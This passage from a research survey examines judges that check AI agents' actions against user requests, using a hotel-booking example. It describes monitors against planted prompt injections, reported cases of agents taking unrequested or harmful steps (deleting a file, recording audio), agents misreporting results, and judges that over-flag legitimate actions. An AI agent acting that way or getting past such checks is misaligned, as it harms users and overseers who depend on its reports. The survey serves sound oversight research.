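No model asked a question on its own. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions and had another language model answer them as the user, with the full list of goals in hand. These are the shares of problems solved by the two models that completed most of the test, using the same wording apart from the added answers:

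| Domain | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, with answers | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog (deliveries) | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Without questions, Qwen found between 44% and 75% of the hidden facts, depending on the domain, so it was often partly right. With answers to its questions, it did better in the blocks domain but was fully correct less often in the other four.

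One likely reason is that the models invented more goals once they had the answers. The share of Qwen's answers with at least one extra goal rose from 11% to 36%, and Gemma's from 17% to 33%. A judge that invents a goal may reject a good plan for failing to meet it.

The simulated user sometimes listed the goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false or confusing information. The models are also fairly small. Some runs ended early, so the percentages cover only the completed problems. Some goals may have been impossible to infer, because a plan has side effects and an observer can't always tell which results the user cared about.

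The study also gave the models the user's own idea of how the task would go, which a judge rarely has. The Lisbon judge has only the agent's plan. If the user did describe what they expected, perhaps "I'll pay when I arrive", the judge could learn more about cancellation from that remark than from the entire original request.

### Where do the priors come from?

The 0.78 in the Lisbon calculation depends on a prior that nobody measured. Keeping every other number the same and changing only the prior gives:

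| Prior for "close" | Posterior for "close" | Probability that the plan is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

CLIPS gives all goals the same prior. That is reasonable in a game with four gems, but it would be odd to treat a limit per night and a limit for the whole stay as equally likely.

Researchers can sometimes measure priors. Scontras and colleagues describe a study of exaggeration in which researchers asked people how likely various prices were for everyday objects. In another study, researchers told people that a speaker had used an unknown word for one of several objects, and asked them to guess which one. Since the word carried no information, the guesses showed which object people already expected the speaker to mean. A booking company could similarly ask customers who typed "under 450 euros" what they meant. That would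 give the judge a prior for customers in general, which it could adjust for the individual customer.

When measuring the prior isn't practical, Scontras and colleagues recommend trying several priors to see whether the conclusion changes. In the table, the probability that the plan is acceptable ranges from 0.60 to 0.86. If the judge would approve the plan at 0.86 but not at 0.60, its verdict depends on the guess about the prior.

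### Do people choose words and actions this way?

The models assume that people choose their words to be understood and their actions to get what they want. Grice's critics point out that speakers also want to be polite or entertaining, and sometimes to mislead. A user who writes "somewhere reasonable, if it's not too much trouble" may have a firm budget and be phrasing it softly to be polite.

Later versions of the rational speech act model allow for some of this by including social aims among the speaker's reasons for choosing a phrase. A listener can also learn one speaker's habits. In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) simulated a teacher and a learner with a plain red block, a plain blue one and a striped blue one. The teacher could mention only one feature of each block, so "blue"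 was ambiguous. Some teachers preferred to mention colour and others texture.

A learner that kept its original assumptions got little benefit from a teacher's consistent preference, but one that adjusted them after each misunderstanding did almost as well as a learner whose teacher avoided ambiguous instructions. There were only three goals and no human speakers, but the idea suits a judge that serves the same person many times. For example, if the user has asked for a hotel "near" a place before and been happy with one three kilometres away, the judge can interpret "near" more loosely. However, the learner improved because the teacher told it when it was wrong, so a judge would need the user to do the same.

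Goals are harder to infer from actions than from words. Suppose a user always books the night before and pays high prices. They may value the freedom to change their mind, or they may just put things off. A model that treats people as roughly rational, with occasional random slips, will wrongly infer a preference from a regular weakness.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants. The paper describes a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. So without assumptions about the planner, a person could want anything and still behave the same way.

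The judge can't identify a person's goal just by preferring the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Someone who wants a good hotel and chooses well would make exactly the same bookings as someone who wants a bad hotel and always chooses the worst option for their own aims, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity can even favour absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.

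They conclude that any such method needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and that observation can't supply them. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. For a hotel booking, a judge needs only modest assumptions, such as that users don't set out to overspend and that they sometimes put things off. The limit they prove is more serious for a judge that tries to learn everything from past bookings than for one that gives more weight to what the user has said.

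### When different goals look the same

Different goals can produce the same behaviour, even in a perfectly rational person. In a few cases this ambiguity is harmless. If someone doubles the score they give every hotel, their ranking and their bookings stay the same. The ambiguity matters in other cases, such as when one user insists on free cancellation and another doesn't care about it. They will book the same rooms as long as every room they see is refundable.

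More varied evidence can separate them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a result that, under certain conditions, a learner can identify experts' reward up to a constant by watching them act in environments that work differently. The paper then has the learner choose the environments. In the hotel case, the useful environment is a page where the refundable room costs 20 euros more. A judge can look for a past trip on which the user faced that choice.

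If what a person says and does fits several goals about equally well, the judge should stay uncertain. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), language models read a few moves in a block-stacking problem and scored a list of possible goals. In one case the move fitted all the goals about equally well, and the model gave them all the same score. That is the right response, and it means that rereading the same evidence won't help the judge.

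### When the true goal is not on the list

The Lisbon calculation included only two goals, "close" and "cheap". Suppose a third goal is possible, a room the user can cancel, with a prior of 0.2, and the other two have priors of 0.4 each. Someone who mainly needs to be able to cancel might write "near the conference" with probability 0.5, and would never accept the non-refundable plan. The posteriors are then 0.64 for "close", 0.16 for "cheap" and 0.20 for the new goal, and the probability that the plan is acceptable falls from 0.78 to 0.62.

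Nothing in the original calculation showed that a goal was missing. The probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1, so a judge can be very confident about the better of two wrong answers. A partial safeguard is to look at the likelihoods before dividing by the total. If every listed goal makes the user's words very unlikely, the true goal may not be on the list. The safeguard fails in this example because a user whose goal was "close" would be quite likely to say "near the conference".

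Inverse reward design has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or a good approximation of it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on their method, also starts from a prior over possible true rewards.

A program can suggest possible goals as a person acts, since listing every possible goal isn't feasible. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied a game in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word being spelled. Its model proposes likely words based on the letters already in place, then uses inverse planning to test whether the person's moves make sense for each one. The model was about as accurate as one that checked hundreds of words every time, but it needed a fraction of the computation and predicted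 people's guesses better. It also reproduced their mistakes when the first letters suggested the wrong word.

A judge could work the same way, with a language model proposing goals and a second step weighing them against the evidence. But the proposals would depend on the cues in the request. "Near the conference" suggests goals about distance and "under 450 euros" suggests goals about money, but nothing in the request suggests that the user is waiting for a visa. To include that possibility, the model would have to start from the plan, identify the room as non-refundable, and generate examples of users for whom that would be a problem.

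## How do existing judges check a proposed step against the request?

Existing judges give a language model the request and one proposed action, ask whether the two fit together, and act on the answer. They mostly skip the probability calculations. They differ in how much information they give the model and in the exact question they ask it. Both choices affect which faults in the Lisbon plan a judge could catch.

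### What Chrome's critic can know

Google announced the User Alignment Critic for its Chrome browser in December 2025. A month later it launched auto browse, the agent the critic checks. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) lists comparing prices on hotel websites as one use of auto browse.

In Parker's account, a planning model reads web pages and decides what to do next. A separate model, the critic, then checks mainly whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes the action and sends feedback to the planner, which can try again or, after repeated failures, hand control back to the user.

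The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, which protects it from instructions that people plant for agents in pages or reviews. Parker concedes that this gives the critic less context, but argues that its job is also simpler, since it only has to approve or reject. Google Cloud later also described the critic as analysing only metadata.

Neither account lists what the metadata contains, so we can only infer whether the critic receives prices. If it receives the type of action, the website and the button's label, it can tell that the agent is proposing to press "Reserve" on a hotel site. That information would be enough to stop an agent that was trying to buy a phone instead. But the 420 euros, the 36 euros of taxes and fees and the cancellation terms are all page content, so the critic probably doesn't receive them. Google may pass it a filtered version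 of the price, but some program would then have to extract the price from the page. If the planner did this, a page that misled the planner could mislead the critic too.

Google's *The new era of browsing* says auto browse can shop while "staying within budget". If the inference above is right, keeping to the budget depends mostly on the planner and the user. Before a purchase, the agent is supposed to pause and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. That pause may protect the Lisbon user more than the critic does, if the screen shows the full bill and the cancellation terms.

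### What counts as an aligned action?

The criterion "serves the user's stated goal" leaves a lot to the model's discretion. Ning and colleagues give a more precise definition, under which an action must serve the user's instruction, have no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and reasonably be seen as contributing to the task.

Opening the page of a hotel that turns out to be full meets all three conditions, because an aligned action may be exploratory or even fail. Paying for the non-refundable room clearly meets the first and third. The verdict therefore depends on the second, but the definition doesn't specify how to decide whether this user would find a 456-euro bill undesirable.

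The researchers used the definition to build MisActBench, a set of 2,264 actions from 558 runs. Three people labelled each action, and the researchers used the majority label. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters). The labellers had an advantage over any judge because their tool also showed them the screen after the action.

Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 followed planted instructions, 210 did harm by mistake, and 228 were harmless but irrelevant. The researchers inserted some of the mistakes. In one run, the user wants the subtitles extracted from a video, and the agent extracts them, then deletes the video.

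Annotators were instructed to prefer "aligned" whenever an action could plausibly support the user's objective. Many people following that rule would label the Lisbon payment "aligned". MisActBench is therefore a good test of whether a judge notices an agent straying from its task, but a weak test for catching an agent's wrong guesses about details the request left out.

### Three ways to compare an action with a request

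*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) treats an agent's proposed steps as instructions and compares them with the user's instructions. A language model first splits the user's messages into separate instructions. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each proposed step contributes to each of the user's instructions. Task Shield adds up a step's scores and flags the step only if the total is 0.

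This rule can pass a step that breaks a limit. Suppose the Lisbon request is split into "book a hotel near the conference", "book three nights" and "spend less than 450 euros", and the payment scores 0.9, 1 and 0 on them. The total is 1.9, so the payment passes, and it would still pass if the bill were 900 euros. The scores measure only how much a step contributes to each goal, so they can't show that breaking a limit should rule the plan out.

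The researchers designed Task Shield to stop planted instructions, and in tests with GPT-4o it cut the success rate of the most effective kind of attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. On the travel tasks, two weaker kinds of attack never succeeded even without the shield, but the share of user tasks completed fell when it was added, from 72.1% to 67.9% under one attack and from 77.1% to 70.7% under the other. Each task was attempted only once, so part of the drop could be chance.

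InferAct, from Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, works backwards from behaviour. It waits until the agent attempts an action from a list of critical ones, such as pressing "Buy Now" in a shop. A language model then reads the agent's actions and infers what task the agent seems to be doing. A second prompt asks whether completing that task would also fulfil the user's request. If not, InferAct alerts the user. (For actions that can come midway through a task, it also asks whether the agent is on the right track.)

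In one example, the user wanted 66-by-66-inch blackout shades, but the agent selected custom-sized ones. InferAct caught the difference, while the simpler judges it was compared with did not.

A proposed step can be more specific than the request, but not less. Buying a grey bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a bench, but buying any bench doesn't fulfil a request for a grey one with metal legs. This rule is sensible because an agent always has to add details, but it gives InferAct no basis for flagging the non-refundable Lisbon room, since "book a non-refundable room" fulfils "book a room". Fang and colleagues assume that the user's task is unambiguous and leave ambiguous requests to separate research.

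The language model inside InferAct can still add requirements that are not in the request. When an agent had correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, GPT-4-Turbo's output suggested that the apple might have needed to be sliced first.

DeAction, which Ning and colleagues built, starts with a fast check. A language model decides whether the action is obviously a step towards the user's goal, such as opening the email program when the task is to send an email, and gives a one-sentence reason. If it has any doubt, the action goes to a longer analysis in four parts:

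1. Does the screen contain planted instructions?
2. What does the action do, given the current screen and the history?
3. What will happen if the agent carries it out?
4. Do the action and its expected outcome fit the user's objective?

If DeAction rejects an action, the agent receives the analysis and proposes another action. The judge receives earlier steps as written summaries, which average 41 tokens each, while a screenshot takes more than a thousand. On a sample of the benchmark, the summaries also led to better verdicts than screenshots.

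The third question is the most useful for the Lisbon booking. "Reserve" may charge the card at once or only hold the room, and a judge that predicts the wrong outcome will reach the wrong verdict on a payment that can't be reversed. DeAction sometimes made this kind of error. It once predicted that a click on a toolbar would change the formatting of some text, but the click opened the print dialog.

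### Why do the earlier methods flag so much?

Ning and colleagues compared the three methods on MisActBench. They summarise each result as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These results use GPT-5.1 Thinking as the underlying model. The last row is a hypothetical judge that flags every action, and the last column is calculated from the published figures.

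| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Aligned actions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | 82.8 | 7% |
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% | 66.9 | 37% |
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | 62.3 | 44% |
| Flag everything | 44.2% | 100% | 61.3 | 100% |

InferAct's F1 is only one point above that of a judge that flags every action without looking at it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, InferAct behaved similarly, flagging 96% of the misaligned actions and about 81% of the aligned ones.

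The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. InferAct was meant for a handful of critical actions, but here it had to judge every step, and it is hard to infer a task from a few clicks. Task Shield was meant for calls to named tools, which have a clearer purpose than a click at a point on the screen. Still, a developer who wanted a judge for every step would run into the same problem.

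DeAction's 7% false-alarm rate also looks better on this benchmark than it would in ordinary use, because 44% of the benchmark's actions are misaligned. If the true share were 5%, then out of 1,000 actions DeAction would catch 38 of the 50 bad ones and flag about 65 of the 950 good ones, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be mistakes.

The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what happens next. In live tests on ordinary desktop tasks, with no attacks and a faster underlying model, DeAction flagged 15.9% of steps. Many of those flags were probably false, yet no agent's success rate fell much. One agent's rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, another's rose from 26.0% to 30.7%, and a third's went from 39.0% to 39.6%. The agents could usually revise the step and carry on. With Task Shield or InferAct, the third agent's success rate fell to about 36.5%. A judge that interrupted the user for each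 flag would annoy them much sooner.

DeAction caught 90% of planted instructions, 74% of harmful mistakes and 68% of irrelevant actions. The last two figures are more relevant to the Lisbon booking, where nobody is attacking the agent.

Later judges can give more informative verdicts. The judge in *OSGuard* (2026) classifies an action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, and gives the agent a reason when it blocks one. The Lisbon payment doesn't fit any of these labels well, because it is clearly related to the task and isn't dangerous in the usual sense, but the user may not want it.

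### Tracing each detail to its source

ProvenanceGuard, a judge built by She and colleagues, comes closest to handling such a case. Its premise is that every part of an aligned action should have a source in the request, the tools' documentation or the results of earlier steps. It checks this in three stages and stops if an action fails one.

| Stage | Predicate | What must be true | Example of a failure |
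|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | ToolProven | The tool has documentation, and it is relevant to a subtask that advances the request | The user wants to request 30 dollars from someone, and the agent chooses the tool that sends money |
| Parameters | ParamProven | With these values the tool can do the subtask, and each value derives from some evidence | The user says 30 dollars, and the agent enters 300 |
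| Interpretation | InterpProven | No different action would also pass the first two tests | The user says to "handle" a request for payment, and the agent pays it |

A value can follow from the evidence without appearing in it. If the user owes two months' rent at 850 dollars a month, the agent can enter 1,700. Some values need no source because the agent is supposed to compose them, such as the text of an email, though the recipient should still be traceable. A language model reads the tool's documentation and decides which parameters are exempt. ProvenanceGuard also skips actions that only gather information, so it would check the Lisbon agent's attempt to book a hotel but not its searches.

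The second stage could catch some of the silent guesses agents make about missing details, but it counts results from earlier steps as evidence. If the booking site had already filled in "1 guest", the agent could cite the site, and a default that nobody chose would pass as traceable. A stricter version would accept a website as evidence for a price, but not for how many people are travelling.

In the third stage, a language model judges whether the context allows more than one admissible action. She and colleagues leave the agent's proposed action out of the prompt so that the model can't simply rationalise it or look for an alternative.

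They compared ProvenanceGuard with two single-prompt judges. The plain judge received the definitions of the three faults. The other was also told to look for the source of each part of the action. These are averages over 11 models:

| | Plain judge | One prompt that asks for sources | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: misaligned runs missed (of 148) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
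| Agent-SafetyBench: aligned runs interrupted (of 34) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench: misaligned runs missed (of 62) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| WorkBench: successful runs interrupted (of 326) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Most of the improvement in catching misaligned runs came from asking for sources, which a single prompt can do. The separate stages helped further on Agent-SafetyBench, and on WorkBench they mainly reduced interruptions. With GPT-5, interruptions of successful WorkBench runs fell from 45.2% under the plain judge to 13.2%, while missed misalignment rose from 2.3% to 7.4%.

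The 2.1% needs some caution because 81% of the Agent-SafetyBench runs were misaligned. A judge that blocked everything would have missed none of them, and the 34 aligned runs are a small sample for measuring needless interruptions. The 326 successful WorkBench runs are more reassuring, though some of those requests may have been underspecified too, so some interruptions may have been justified.

The runs also had only about two steps each, many fewer than a hotel booking takes. Most of the misaligned runs had gone wrong by the second step.

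The first stage takes the subtask from the agent's plan, which a language model had to reconstruct, and checks only that the tool suits that subtask. If the plan says "secure the cheapest rate before it sells out", a tool that books non-refundable rooms is a good fit. She and colleagues acknowledge that a plan can justify an action and still depart from what the user asked for.

### Must the context leave only one action?

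The third stage has a more basic difficulty with the Lisbon request. Suppose the agent's search returns three rooms, all a short walk from the venue:

| Room | Advertised price | Full bill | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the original plan) | 420 euros | 456 euros | None |
| B | 404 euros | 440 euros | Free |
| C | 409 euros | 445 euros | Free |

The agent proposes room B, which satisfies every likely reading of the request. But booking room C would also use the right tool, with values that trace back to the request and the search results. If B and C are different actions, InterpProven fails and the judge blocks the booking. It would also block C, because B qualifies too. Taken literally, the condition lets an agent book only when exactly one room qualifies.

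The formula does allow for this, because it excludes alternatives that are equivalent to the proposed action. But it doesn't define equivalence, and the verdicts depend on the definition:

| Two bookings are equivalent if | Verdict on room A | Verdict on room B |
|---|---|---|
| They are for the same room and dates | Rejected, because B and C also qualify | Rejected, because C also qualifies |
| Both fit some reading of the request's words | Approved | Approved |
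| The user would be equally happy with either | Rejected | Rejected if "under 450 euros" might mean the advertised price, because A then qualifies too |

The first definition produces constant false rejections, and the second leads the judge to approve the plan that caused the original problem. The third is the sensible one, but applying it requires information about which differences matter to the user, and that is what the judge was meant to determine.

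Even the third definition can reject room B. If the limit might refer to the advertised price, room A is also admissible, and the user might not be equally happy with it. So the judge blocks B, which is fine on either reading, because A, a worse room, is fine on one of them. The definition tests whether the context settles what to do, but the judge needs to know whether this particular booking is acceptable however the open questions are settled. CLIPS, the assistant that opened the door leading to both likely gems, would fail the definition's test but passes the one the judge needs.

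Hiding the proposal makes this harder to fix, because a model that hasn't been told the agent chose room B can count the alternatives but can't check B against each reading. One remedy would be to have the model list the plausible readings before seeing the proposal, which keeps the protection against rationalising. The judge would then reveal the proposal and have the model check whether it is acceptable under each reading. Room B would pass, and room A would fail on the total and possibly on cancellation.

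The language model may treat similar hotels as equivalent without being told to. WorkBench can't test this, because each of its tasks has an expected sequence of actions, while a request for a hotel usually has many good answers.

### What step-by-step checks miss

A run can succeed even if one of its steps falls outside the user's request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore separates task alignment, which applies to the whole run, from action alignment, which applies to each step. In its example, a cooking assistant asked to suggest recipes also turns on the microphone and records the conversation in the room. The user still gets the recipes, so only a check of the individual steps reveals the problem.

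Steps that are each allowed can also break a rule together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys office supplies and may spend up to 100 dollars per purchase and 250 dollars per day. It makes three purchases of 90 dollars, each within the purchase limit, but the total of 270 dollars exceeds the daily limit.

Another of their examples is closer to the Lisbon plan. An insurer requires a manager's review if a customer's past losses exceed 250,000 dollars. The first document lists losses of 210,000, so the application passes the check. A later document adds 75,000, which takes the total over the threshold, but nothing repeats the check. In Lisbon, a judge might compare the advertised 420 euros with the limit when the agent selects the room, and approve. The 36 euros appear at checkout, where another check covers only whether the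 payment form is correct. Both checks are carried out correctly, but the user pays 456 euros, which is over the limit.

Kurady and colleagues argue that a more accurate step judge wouldn't help, because no single step contains the evidence. That is true of a judge that sees only one step, but DeAction also sees summaries of earlier steps and could add up the charges if the summaries preserved them. However, its prompt instructs the model to analyse only the current action, and a 41-token summary of a booking page may well leave out a city tax. Kurady and colleagues describe a related failure, in which each summary is faithful to the one before it but the record drifts from the original. They propose recomputing the total from the original records before the agent commits to anything.

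*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) tested a running total on groups of agents making purchases. Every purchase was within its own limit. When only individual purchases were checked, the agents overspent in all 300 runs, spending 2.4 times the permitted amount on average. Adding a shared budget stopped the overspending, but the agents then used only about 48% of what they were allowed. A judge that sets money aside for charges that aren't yet known will also reject some hotels that would have fitted the budget.

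### Judges of whole plans

Dantas and colleagues point out that a step judge can't examine steps the agent hasn't generated yet. A judge with the complete plan, however, can add up the charges in advance.

The simplest method is to instruct the judge with a prompt. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) has its judge check, among other things, whether every part of the user's request corresponds to at least one step of the plan. To avoid flagging too much, the judge approves by default and objects only to a specific defect that a different plan would fix. The Lisbon plan would probably pass, because it has a step for the hotel, the dates and the price. The request doesn't mention cancellation, so this check doesn't cover it.

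Jia and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Task Shield, call their set of specialised judges the Goal-Plan-Action framework. Besides its judges of plan quality and plan adherence, the framework has judges for how the agent chooses and uses tools, and for the logic and efficiency of the run. On 59 test runs with 281 known errors, the specialised judges together found 95% of the errors. A single judge found at most 55%, even when given a description of how the agent worked. The gap was wider for minor errors, of which the specialised judges found 81% and the single judge at most 30%.

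The judge of plan quality was the weakest of them. Only 14 of the errors concerned the plan, and the judge found 10 of these, but about 17 of its 27 flags matched no known error. Some of those may have been real errors that the annotators missed. The judge was also the least consistent when it scored the same run repeatedly. Its agreement was 0.63, where 1 is perfect, though an automatically improved prompt raised this to 0.81.

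"Quality" here is stricter than fidelity. The judge checks for the smallest set of subtasks and the best tool for each, so it could mark down a plan that checks three hotel sites when one would do, even if the user would be happy with the result. It extracted the plans from finished runs, so the test doesn't show how well it would judge a plan before it was carried out.

Checking whether an agent followed its plan is also hard. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, agreement between the two annotators was low, and a program with fixed rules agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Approving a plan therefore doesn't replace checking the payment step when the agent reaches it.

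Structural verifiers examine how the steps of a plan connect. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns a plan into a graph, with a node for each step and a link wherever one step follows or depends on another. A graph neural network then scores the whole plan and estimates the risk of error at each step and link. To train it, the researchers damaged correct plans, for example by swapping a tool for a similar one or removing a middle step. If a plan's score is low, a language model repairs the risky parts.

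In one example, a plan produces two images, a poster and a chart, and sends each to the tool meant for the other. Each step sounds reasonable when read alone, but the mistake is in how the steps are connected.

The results suggest that a language model isn't good at finding such faults by rereading its own plan. GPT-4o's plans for everyday services, such as web search and shopping, exactly matched the reference plan in 72.8% of cases. This fell to 48.2% when the model reviewed and revised the plans without further guidance, but was 78.8% with the graph verifier. Some of the revised plans may have been valid alternatives, since only an exact match counted.

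A structural verifier could catch a Lisbon plan that pays for the room before looking up the conference dates. It would be much less likely to catch the real plan's faults, because searching, choosing a room and paying follow logically from one another whether or not the room is refundable.

To check the content of a plan as well as its structure, a judge needs a description of what each step should achieve. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the planning model provides this by writing tests for each subtask, either as Python code or in ordinary language. A subtask must pass all its tests. With GPT-4.1 as the planner, this system solved 41.2% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems, compared with 29.0% for a similar system whose judge had only the subtask's instructions. But with Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, the second system did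 better on questions that required searching several documents, by 79.0% to 64.6%.

Tests like these can catch an agent that fails to carry out the plan, but they rely on the planner's understanding of the request. If the planner takes "under 450 euros" to mean the advertised price, it will write a test that compares 420 with 450, and the Lisbon booking will pass.

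## How can a request become a list of criteria without inventing requirements?

A judge can turn the request into a rubric, a list of criteria, and check the plan or finished run against each one instead of relying on the planner's tests. For the Lisbon request, the criteria might be a hotel room in the city, the right three nights, a short trip to the venue and a bill under 450 euros.

Early judges of web agents had no rubric. *WebVoyager* (2024), a benchmark of tasks on live websites, gave GPT-4V the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots, and asked whether the agent had succeeded. A long run can produce dozens of screenshots, and the one showing the 36 euros of taxes and fees may come in the middle. A model with no list of things to look for can easily miss it, and a verdict of "success" doesn't show whether the model checked for those charges.

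*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a rubric with a judge called WebJudge. A language model lists the key points of the task, such as the location and rating in a restaurant search. It scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, keeps the most relevant ones, and then gives a single verdict based on the task, the key points, those screenshots and the agent's actions. WebJudge ignores the agent's final message because agents sometimes make things up there. In its first tests, it agreed with human graders about 85% of the time.

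A list also helps a judge avoid choosing answers that merely look good, but most of the benefit depends on having the right criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to rank, often because the worse answer is longer, tidier or more confident. Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer 56.4% of the time with no rubric, 58.0% with a rubric it wrote itself, and 85.3% with a rubric that people had written.

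### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026, judges finished runs in six stages:

1. A language model writes the rubric from the request alone, without seeing what the agent did.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the program keeps the best few for each.
3. A model extracts evidence from those screenshots and decides which conditional criteria apply.
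4. A model scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's text record and once with the screenshots. A difference between the two can expose a false claim.
5. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
6. A final step decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

This is thorough but slow. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 language model calls. But the verifier can catch small errors, such as an agent reporting a 6.2% improvement when the page it had read gave 2.8%.

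The search for side effects is separate because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. In one task, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. A Lisbon rubric about price and location wouldn't cover travel insurance, so only this search would likely catch an agent that bought some.

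Conditional criteria handle requests that contain an "if". One user asked what a window seat costs on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on certain dates, or to be told if there were no flights. Whether the agent should give a price isn't known when the rubric is written, so the price criterion applies only if the flights exist.

The verifier then calculates a process score, which measures how well the agent carried out the task:

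process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

In the AirAsia run, the flights existed. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for searching correctly, 7 of 7 for checking availability and 1 of 4 for the seat price, so its score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the seat-price criterion would not have counted toward the points earned or the points possible, and the score would have been 9/9.

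### How rubrics go wrong

Phantom criteria are requirements that are neither stated in the request nor needed to fulfill it. One user asked for a live music event in Nashville and some songs on Spotify by its performers. An earlier version of the verifier added criteria for ticket prices, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent failed with a score of 5 out of 9, but would have passed with 5 out of 6 without those three criteria.

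The same thing happened when a user wanted the name and address of the coffee shop closest to the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta. The old rubric also required the total price of the stay and the hotel's street address, and the agent failed with 2 points out of 8. The improved rubric gave points for searching correctly, finding the cheapest hotel and finding the coffee shop, and the agent scored 9 out of 9.

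A rubric can also deduct points for the same error several times. An agent had to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The improved verifier deducts points for choosing the wrong singer but not for the lookup, which was reasonable given that choice. Likewise, if the Lisbon agent picked the wrong conference, it should lose points for that mistake but not for the wrong dates and location that follow from it.

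Rosset and colleagues found that when a model wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, its criteria were lenient or matched the agent's behaviour. A judge that has already read "420 euros" in the Lisbon plan might write the criterion "the advertised rate is under 450 euros" and pass the plan.

The model can make that mistake even without seeing the plan, by replacing what the user asked about with something similar. Rosset and colleagues assigned an AI research agent to improve the verifier, and the agent added a rule against this. The rule's example was a rubric that checks the number of remote job postings when the user asked how many people work remotely.

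During the verifier's development, its agreement with human labels rose from a kappa near zero to about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues credit good rubric design with about half of that gain, though they call the evidence anecdotal. It comes from one expert's record of 32 successive experiments, and no controlled test isolated the rubric's contribution.

### Why keep process and outcome apart?

An agent can earn a high process score even when the user gets nothing. If the hotel's website is down and the agent reports this and stops, it earns full process credit, but the outcome is a failure because the user still has no room. The boy-band example also needs separate process and outcome verdicts, since the agent's later steps were consistent with its mistake but it gave the user the wrong net worth.

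A separate outcome verdict also guards against serious errors that an average score can hide. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) corrupted the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 office tasks. None of the 38 programs that checked the documents failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the number was one item among many.

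A rubric score could also hide a missed Lisbon budget, much as WebShop's reward did. If the budget were worth 2 points out of 12, a plan that missed only the budget would score 10 out of 12, or about 0.83, and still clear the 0.8 that Rosset and colleagues use as the pass mark for process. Shi and colleagues recommend strict pass-or-fail checks for core facts, with partial scores alongside them. A judge of plans could make every hard constraint pass-or-fail and use points only for soft preferences.

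### How often does it agree with people?

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of finished runs that people had labelled. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs, and outside annotators labelled the other 106. One small model, Fara-7B, had produced them all. These are the results for outcome, with the two older judges tested on both their original models and the verifier's own model, GPT-5.2:

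| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 runs | False approvals | False rejections | Kappa, 106 runs | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
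| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

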